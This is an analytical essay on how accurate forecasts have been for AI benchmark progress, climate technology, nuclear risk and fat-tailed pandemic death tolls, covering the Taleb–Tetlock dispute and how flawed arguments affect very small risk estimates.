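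Some questions, including whether humanity would survive, were about the year 2100, but others had deadlines within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how participants did on those 38.

The largest surprises were about AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: MATH (difficult high-school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025.

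| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off on each. One underestimate would prove little, but four on the same subject are hard to attribute to bad luck unless they had a common cause.

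Participants made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

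On all six of these questions, the domain experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate. Their better AI scores may therefore be due partly to a general optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge of AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

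Two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of whether someone can foresee a break in a trend, which forecasting a transformative event usually requires.

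The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change method but not trend extrapolation. Tetlock and colleagues also found that averages beat most of the individuals in them, and that averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and almost everyone in the tournament seems to have made the same error about AI.

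### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers had hoped to use the near-term questions to find out whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on those questions therefore gave no reason to favour higher or lower estimates of the chance of disaster by 2100.

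Skill at near-term forecasting may have no bearing on estimates of such risks, or 38 questions may have measured that skill too poorly to reveal a link. If the true correlation between people's skill and their view of a certain risk was 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in their scores reflected skill rather than luck, the expected correlation with the scores would be 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. Even with no link, chance would produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples of 169 people. The study could therefore have missed a moderate link. Its result doesn't support citing forecasters' short-term records as evidence for high or low estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't prove that such records are irrelevant.

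Tetlock's 1997 group produced a similar result over a longer period. Its members also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists had better scores for the first two periods, because nobody used a nuclear weapon in either. They had also forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately. But their estimates for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's, so their better record is no reason to prefer a higher or lower figure for the coming decades.

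The specialists' good scores on nuclear war are also weak evidence of skill, because when an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with average Brier scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. They also point out that nobody can tell whether the real annual risk was 5% or a tiny fraction of that. At 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years would still have been 28% (0.95²⁵).

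In a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected it later, who had a slight and statistically insignificant advantage. Those who expected HLMI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But people can also agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if they disagree about how much the scores have to do with general ability, which one good year of benchmark forecasts can't settle.

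### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have competed to predict developments in AI since at least 2018. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports on a tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks progress in the field, ran from December 2018 to December 2019. It drew 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. The community's average Brier score was 0.146, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if 18% of the events had happened, someone who said 18% every time would have scored 0.148, so the average alone doesn't show how much the forecasters knew. Many of the questions had not yet resolved, so a bias towards early events could also have affected the score.

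A later contest produced one of the best-known failures to foresee AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had forecasters from the company Hypermind predict the best scores on benchmarks, including MATH, for the end of June in each of the next four years. The best MATH score at the end of June 2022 was 50.3%, well outside the forecasters' prediction intervals according to Steinhardt's follow-up, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

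He repeated the exercise for 2023, and progress again exceeded the forecasts. Two summaries of the contest agree that forecasters underestimated progress but differ over which group did worst. Sarma and colleagues write that Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated it by the widest margins, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated. They add that by the second year machine learning researchers had improved and superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The contest compares the groups on only a handful of benchmarks, too few to support a general rule about whom to trust.

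A newer set of forecasts did much better. AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI developments by the end of 2025. The respondents were far from typical. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

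| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
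| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the five benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exact for two, too low for two and too high for one. Reasonable forecasts might produce such a mix. However, AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best programming score from 55% to 71.7%, so the respondents who answered afterwards had less of the year's progress left to predict.

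The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure based partly on data from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8 times. Even people who were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly didn't foresee how fast customers' spending on it would grow. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

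The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI judged that all three had risen. The median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. But three related questions can't show much about anyone's skill, especially when OpenAI decides the ratings itself.

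An individual's record can differ from the median's. A forecaster who took the survey in December 2024 scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts of benchmark scores were somewhat too optimistic, while the median was about right. Her revenue forecast was much too low, as was the median.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced the next edition, which covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people do their work. Nobody can grade its forecasts fairly before the end of 2026.

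The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has had little time to build a record either. It began in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that it had completed three rounds by that November, on general AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption. Any forecasts panelists gave for the end of 2026 also can't be checked until then. The panel could eventually be more informative than the one-off surveys, because it asks the same kinds of people over several years.

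### Intervals that can't all be right

Evaluators can sometimes show, before anyone knows the outcome, that a group's intervals are too narrow. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini observed that many people held very confident opinions about where the field was going. He asked readers to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving 90% intervals for numerical answers.

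Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that readers were overconfident across all the questions. One question was what percentage of other participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. A reader who had no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but most gave narrow ranges, and the ranges were so far apart that no single result could fall inside more than half of them.

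If all the readers were calibrated, about 90% of their intervals would contain the answers over many questions. On the programming question, no outcome can fall within more than 50% of the intervals, and if AI does something few people expected, the share will be lower. An unlucky year therefore can't explain the shortfall.

The test can detect overconfidence only when readers disagree. If every reader had given the interval from 80% to 85%, Carlini would have had to wait until 2027 to learn whether they were overconfident. The test also can't identify which readers were overconfident, since up to half of them may turn out to be right. The respondents were all readers of one researcher's website and may have spent little time on their answers.

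Few of the other records include interval coverage, which is how often forecasters' intervals contained the answer. The Good Judgment Project asked people to choose among answers, so its hit rates measure calibration in a different way. Steinhardt's first MATH result is a single miss. The published summary of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives medians and probabilities, and the analysis of the 2025 survey mainly compares medians with results, so neither shows the coverage of a typical person's 80% or 90% intervals.

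### Why forecasters were surprised

The errors about AI could have three explanations, each requiring a different correction. If forecasters systematically underestimate AI, they should move their dates earlier. If their intervals are too narrow, they should widen them to include both earlier and later dates. If they mostly missed one development that affected many questions, they need to learn about that development, and the number of missed questions exaggerates how poorly they forecast.

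The evidence for systematic underestimation comes mainly from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress two years in a row, and both groups in the persuasion tournament underestimated all four AI outcomes. The 2025 respondents came close on most benchmarks, but both they and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Results on Dillon's Metaculus questions also suggested that forecasters had expected AI milestones slightly too soon. Underestimation was therefore common among certain groups in certain years, which does not justify moving every new AI forecast earlier. Revenue is the clearest case in which even optimists' forecasts were too low.

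Much of the evidence from 2021 and 2022 also reflects the same error, because the forecasters all failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve. MATH appears in both Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament, and the Olympiad question is about mathematics too. Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an AI Impacts survey a few months earlier, machine learning researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay.

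On the four AI outcomes, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. If all four had a single cause, the evidence would be closer to a single ratio, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The actual strength of the evidence is probably between these extremes, nearer the lower one.

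A single surprise can't explain all of these errors, though. Steinhardt's forecasters knew the 2022 result when they forecast 2023, and they were still too low. Either AI surprised them twice or some of them didn't change their methods enough after the first miss. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that resolved within months, where expecting little change is often right. The same habit would produce repeated errors on a quantity that is growing fast.

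Overly narrow intervals explain part of the record that the other two explanations don't. The tournament participants' forecasts were too low for AI and too high for climate technology, and a bias against AI wouldn't produce the second error. Carlini's result doesn't depend on any surprise, and it agrees with the laboratory experiments and the forecasts by financial executives, which had nothing to do with AI. The Good Judgment Project shows that forecasters can avoid overconfidence, but its forecasters had training, quick feedback and questions with a short list of answers. Forecasters of transformative events usually have none of these. For them, the evidence for widening their distributions is stronger than the evidence for moving them earlier.

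It is harder to say how much wider the ranges should be, because nobody has measured the coverage of many independent technology forecasts over ten or twenty years. Tetlock's study is the closest in length, but its forecasters gave probabilities for fixed deadlines, on subjects chosen because they change slowly.

### Dates and distributions from the same people

None of these records shows whether people forecast better by giving a date or a distribution. The dated predictions about AI and the probability forecasts came from different people, who answered different questions over different periods. Comparing their success rates would mix the effect of the format with differences in the forecasters' skill and the difficulty of the questions.

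A fair test of single dates against probability distributions would have each person give both. The persuasion tournament could supply some of the data, because participants forecast the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold. Researchers could use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to compare the accuracy of each person's median year with that of their full distribution. The published results give the forecast probability that AI would win gold by 2025 but don't include this comparison.

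One such question wouldn't be enough to compare the two formats, because either can score better on a single event. In the earlier example, forecaster A's median would score better than her distribution if the event came in year 5, and worse if it came in year 8. A well-calibrated forecaster expects to gain from giving the distribution, but one whose distribution is badly wrong may not. A judge would need both answers from many people, on many events whose dates don't all depend on the same advance, to find out how often real forecasters gain.

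## Forecasting catastrophes whose size can vary enormously

Forecasters can be right about whether a catastrophe will happen and still leave planners with little idea of how much harm to expect. The problem is worst when a few events cause most of the harm. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounted for almost 40% of the deaths.

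### A threshold and what lies beyond it

The Pareto law is the simplest model of a fat tail. Under this law, the chance that a loss exceeds K is proportional to K^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Raising K tenfold makes that chance 100 times smaller when α is 2, but only 10 times smaller when α is 1.

A loss that has passed K goes on to pass a larger size x with probability (K/x)^α. The average size of losses above K is therefore

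K + ∫ (K/x)^α dx = K + K/(α − 1) = Kα/(α − 1),

where the integral runs from K to infinity. The average is 2K when α is 2 and 11K when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, it is infinite, which never happens with the lognormal waiting times in the earlier examples.

Suppose several forecasters all correctly give a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people in the next decade. The table shows the average death toll of such a pandemic for different values of α. The last column caps any pandemic's death toll at 8 billion, roughly the world's population.

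| α | Chance that a toll above 10 million also passes 100 million | Average toll, no upper limit | Average toll, limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 20 million | 20 million |
| 1.1 | 8% | 110 million | 59 million |
| 1 | 10% | infinite | 77 million |
| 0.7 | 20% | infinite | 224 million |

The limit makes every average finite, but the largest is still 11 times the smallest. Multiplying these averages by the 1% chance gives between 200,000 and 2.2 million expected deaths over the decade.

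### Why COVID-19 forecasts came under attack

A dispute about COVID-19 drew forecasters' attention to this problem. In June 2020 Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that forecasts of the pandemic had largely failed. New York's governor had cited projections that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Eight models' forecasts of American deaths in a single week, made about three weeks ahead, ranged from 2,419 to 11,190.

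Ioannidis and his co-authors blamed the inaccurate forecasts on poor early data, models in which everyone was equally likely to infect everyone else, and the way exponential growth magnifies small errors. They also suspected that extreme forecasts were more likely to be published. They argued that acting on such forecasts had done harm, because people with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals and cancer patients had to wait for treatment. They accepted "better-safe-than-sorry" measures at the start of an outbreak, but objected to keeping them once better evidence had made the worst forecasts implausible.

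Later evaluations support much of their criticism. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examines about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. When cases were rising in three of the large waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the teams' 95% intervals. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models the CDC listed did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

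Some of the older examples in the 2020 article are weaker. It counts as a failure a British forecast of 50 to 150,000 deaths from a livestock disease, although the actual toll was close to 50. In June 2020, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Gelman, 2020) that one of Ioannidis's own forecasts was already wrong. Ioannidis had estimated in April that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season. The final version of the 2020 article recommends carefully modelling full distributions instead of focusing on single numbers.

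### The objection to single forecasts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, thought the problem was more fundamental than bad models. He published a statement on the same day as Ioannidis's article (Taleb, 2020), then expanded it with Bar-Yam and Cirillo into a reply, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020). They argued that it was wrong to forecast pandemic deaths with a single number, even if that number turned out to be right.

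Forecasters normally rely on the average of past cases to settle down as they collect more of them. If α is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, there is no finite average. If α is only slightly above 1, the average of past cases settles extremely slowly. For an α of about 1.13, Taleb and his co-authors estimate that an average would need 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

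They also showed how an epidemic could produce such a tail. Suppose an outbreak grows by a factor of e^r, and the chance that r exceeds any value s is e^(−λs), which falls quickly as s rises. The chance that the outbreak grows by more than a factor of x is then the chance that r exceeds ln x:

e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ).

This is a Pareto law with α equal to λ. A forecaster can therefore know the growth rate fairly well and still have almost no idea of the final toll. If the growth lasts twice as long at the same rate, α halves, so stopping it early also makes the tail thinner. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the model exaggerates the largest tolls.

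Taleb and his co-authors argued that failed forecasts were no reason to wait. In March 2020 Ioannidis had complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Taleb and his co-authors replied that a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill should get off the plane. If a threat could multiply and endanger a whole society, they wanted evidence that it was harmless before anyone relaxed. They preferred cheap early measures, such as masks, quarantine for long-distance travellers and limits on events where one person could infect many others. They described lockdowns as the result of failing to take such measures in time.

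They added that a forecast can make people act in ways that make it wrong. This could explain some of the unused hospital beds in New York. It is a less convincing excuse for forecasts made a week or two ahead, because behaviour has less time to change.

### What 72 epidemics can show

The claim that pandemic deaths have an α below 1 comes from Cirillo and Taleb's list. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. One of its main results is that, for many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold roughly follow a single family of curves, whatever the smaller values look like. The chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y is approximately

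(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how fat the tail is. When ξ is positive and y is large, the distribution is close to a Pareto law with α = 1/ξ.

These curves have no upper limit when ξ is positive, so Cirillo and Taleb first rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population mapped to infinity. This barely changed the tolls in their list, and even the Black Death's rose only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. They then fitted the curve to the epidemics that had killed more than about 200,000 people, which made up a third of their list. They estimated ξ at 1.62, which makes α about 0.62. Converted back to real deaths, their estimate of the average toll above the threshold was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

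About 25 epidemics are too few to estimate α precisely. The standard error of ξ was 0.52, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6 for ξ, or 0.4 to 1.7 for α. If α were 1.7, the average toll among epidemics with tolls above K would be only about 2.5K. Cirillo and Taleb conceded in a footnote that more data might lead to a finite estimate of the average.

They tested their estimate by changing every toll at random by up to 20%, and separately by deleting up to seven epidemics at random. ξ was above 1 in all 10,000 repetitions of each test. These tests show that the estimate doesn't depend on small errors or a few particular entries, but they can't show what happens if the list is missing a certain kind of epidemic.

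Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 outbreaks were the most famous in history, and that thousands of others might have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory is meant for studying the largest events. That is a good answer about the shape of the tail, since outbreaks that killed 5,000 people don't affect a curve that starts at 200,000. But missing outbreaks do affect the estimate of how often a new one becomes a disaster. Of the 72 listed epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people, 25 (35%) killed more than 200,000. If there were really 2,000 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and the list had missed only those with fewer than 200,000, the figure would be about 1%.

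*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) names ten epidemics missing from the list that each killed more than 10,000 people, all of them in Spain. It also notes that the list contains only the Black Death between the epidemics of 735 and 1485. If chroniclers recorded the worst plagues and left out middling ones, the tail would look fatter than it was.

Corral then fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, to the same data. It matched the data at least as well as the Pareto law. Among the 21 largest epidemics, he couldn't tell the two apart. His estimate of α also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to more than 1 at the highest thresholds, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal.

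The expected toll depends heavily on the choice of curve. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral asked what final toll to expect for an epidemic that had already become that large. The 18 such epidemics in the list killed 21 million people on average, but the lognormal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and a Pareto law with α below 1 gave an infinite one. He treated this as a mathematical exercise and concluded that such results may depend more on the model's assumptions than on the data. He also thought a Pareto tail was plausible in theory. In a simple model where each infected person infects one other on average, α is 0.5, and efforts to contain a large epidemic may push transmission towards that rate.

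A larger set of data also suggests a fat tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic killed per year, and found an α of 0.71. This agrees with Cirillo and Taleb's result, which is encouraging, but the agreement is loose because a short epidemic can have a high intensity and still kill relatively few people. They left out epidemics after 1945 so that vaccines and modern treatments wouldn't affect the results, which means their curve describes diseases that spread without those defences.

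These studies give good evidence that the worst epidemics are vastly larger than typical ones, and that the average of past death tolls is a poor predictor of the next one. They don't establish that α is below 1, or even that the tail follows a Pareto law. The case against forecasting a single death toll holds without either claim, because under Corral's lognormal the average is also far above the toll of most epidemics.

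### Misses and false alarms

Taleb and his co-authors had also called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade", because its tournaments score yes-or-no questions while the harm from a disaster depends on its size. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to measure tail risk.

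Tetlock and his co-authors used signal detection theory to compare the two programmes. The theory treats a forecaster's skill at telling real threats from false ones separately from the decision about how readily to raise the alarm. More skilled forecasters allow an organisation to catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. The table gives their illustration, based on rough estimates of accuracy in the tournaments.

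| Share of real threats caught | Harmless cases that set off an alarm, superforecasters | Harmless cases that set off an alarm, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Superforecasting research aims to move people from the right-hand column to the middle one. Taleb wants them to move to the bottom row when a threat could ruin a whole society. The columns differ much less in that row, so better forecasting helps less when the aim is to miss almost nothing.

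Whether moving from the top row to the bottom is worthwhile depends on how common real threats are. Suppose superforecasters assess 10,000 possible threats, of which 100 are real. The move catches 49 more real threats and adds about 7,300 false alarms, or 150 for each extra threat caught. If only one of the 10,000 is real, the ratio rises to about 15,000 false alarms for each extra threat caught. Masks and a brief quarantine for travellers might be worthwhile even with 150 false alarms for each pandemic prevented, but closing an economy that often probably wouldn't be.

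Someone who recommends precaution needs at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Tetlock and his co-authors argued that without one, anybody with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, and gave genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as examples. Taleb and colleagues had tried to avoid this by limiting their precautionary rule to threats that multiply and endanger whole societies. But a theorem about fat tails can't determine whether a new threat belongs in that group or how likely it is to begin, so someone still has to judge both.

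Tetlock and his co-authors expected the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events became rarer, and acknowledged that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle tail risks.

### Tail probability and tail expectation

Taleb answered in 2023 with three other co-authors. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguished the probability P(K) that a loss exceeds K from the tail expectation G(K), which is the expected harm from losses above K when smaller losses count as zero. The two are related by

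G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx,

where the integral again runs from K to infinity. Someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the size of the threshold calculates only the first term. In the earlier example with an α of 1.1 and no upper limit, that term is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 deaths. The second term is a million.

Their new result concerns the reverse calculation, from a probability to a size. Under a Pareto law, the size that a loss has probability P of exceeding is proportional to P^(−1/α). If a forecaster says 1% when the truth is 0.5%, the size at the true probability is 1.4 times the size at the forecast probability when α is 2, and four times when α is 0.5. Taleb and his new co-authors then treated P itself as uncertain and gave it a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average of the corresponding size is finite only if α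 is greater than 1/a, so a small error in the probability can go with an infinite expected error in the size.

The proof is sound, but the infinite average comes from the chance that P is almost zero. When α is 0.62, the average is infinite only if a is about 1.6 or less. For a probability of around 1%, that requires a standard deviation of at least 0.8 percentage points, so the forecaster would hardly know the probability. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.3 points has an a of about 10, and her average is finite for any α above 0.1. The result is therefore a serious warning about probabilities that rest on little evidence, including most estimates for extreme catastrophes, but a weaker objection to those based on good evidence.

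Skill at predicting P(K) provides some information about G(K), contrary to what Taleb and colleagues claimed, because G(K) is also P(K) multiplied by the average loss above K. If the chance of a pandemic above 10 million deaths rises from 1% to 10% and the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected harm rises tenfold. In the earlier table, moving from the thinnest tail to the fattest raises it about elevenfold, so ignoring either factor could cause an error of about the same size. Taleb and colleagues also noted that the two can move in opposite directions if disasters become rarer but much larger.

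Some decisions depend mainly on a threshold. An engineer choosing a dyke's height, for example, needs to know how likely the sea is to rise above it, which is a tail probability. The 2020 article praised the Dutch for designing their dykes around extreme sea levels instead of the average, but it was wrong to claim that tail probabilities are essentially useless for managing risk. They aren't enough, however, for an insurer who must pay for all the damage when the water comes over the dyke.

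Ioannidis and his co-authors were right that many COVID-19 forecasts were poor and far too confident. This didn't show that early precautions were a mistake, and they didn't claim it did. Taleb's side was right that a single expected toll or threshold can't describe a fat-tailed risk. Tetlock's side was right that deciding on precautions requires probabilities, but it hasn't yet shown that its methods can estimate them for the rarest disasters.

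### The part of the curve that nobody has seen

A full loss distribution gives the probability that a loss will exceed each possible size, so P(K) and G(K) can be calculated from it for any threshold K. Insurers call it an exceedance probability function and use it to set premiums. A hospital can use the same curve to find the chance that patients will outnumber its beds, and a government can use it to estimate how much a vaccine factory would save in moderate and severe pandemics.

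*Pandemic risk* describes such a curve for influenza. For moderate pandemics, the curve is based on six pandemics since the 1700s that killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 million to 6 million people in 2017. For more severe pandemics, it follows the output of an earlier model. This part of the curve is less certain, but it covers the pandemics that would do the most harm.

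The fatter the tail, the more the expected harm depends on events larger than any in the data. In the table of pandemic tolls, with an α of 0.7 and a limit of 8 billion, pandemics that kill more than 10 million people have an average toll of 224 million. About 78% of that average comes from deaths beyond the first 137.5 million in a pandemic, and no epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list killed more than that. With an α of 2, the share is only 4%.

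A forecaster could measure past catastrophes by the share of the world's population they killed instead of the number of deaths. By Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, the Black Death would then count as about 2.7 billion deaths today, so the record would include events much further into the tail. But Corral questioned whether tolls grow in proportion to the world's population. Medicine has also improved since the 14th century, while air travel can spread a disease much faster, and the old records can't show which change matters more.

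Even estimates for events within the record can be unreliable. The corrected paper by Marani and colleagues estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 879 years. The original abstract gave 400 years, and the corrected figure lies far outside its 95% interval of 332 to 489. The influenza study cites an insurance model that put the annual risk of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%, or once in 100 to 200 years.

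Before the correction, Marani and colleagues also estimated in a conference abstract that a pandemic would kill most of humanity about once in 12,000 years or less, if a vaccine took a year to arrive. Killing half the world's population in a year would require an intensity almost 90 times that of the 1918 influenza, the highest in their data. If the Pareto law continued that far with the same α of 0.71, the corrected figures would imply such a pandemic about once in 21,000 years. If α were 2 for everything worse than 1918, they would imply one about once in 7 million years. Both curves would fit the epidemics of 1600 to 1945 equally well.

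## Evidence needed for a probability of global catastrophe

An estimate of one pandemic in 7 million years is no more reliable than the curve used to calculate it. Any very small probability calculated for an event that has never happened has this problem, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be much larger than the probability itself.

### If the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. To find the overall chance, a reader must also allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

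P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The first product is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument fails.

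The result depends on two numbers that the report doesn't give. The table shows the overall risk for other values of these numbers, with the calculated risk held at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument fails | Overall risk if failure leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe | Overall risk if failure leaves a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
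| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

A reader who would think the catastrophe very unlikely even without the report can accept its figure with little correction. The correction also hardly matters for larger risks, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk barely changes it.

A flaw in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and his co-authors accept this for ordinary risks, but a one-in-a-billion estimate can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the example's risk to about one in 10 million.

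Another objection is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the formula might seem to rule out every action. Ord and his co-authors reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. That reply wouldn't apply to an experiment if physicists have described a specific way it could destroy the Earth.

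### What the collider studies show

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars astronomers can see.

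Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. To judge whether that rate is realistic, they looked at other fields. One statistical model implied that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had flaws, mostly from rounding and copying.

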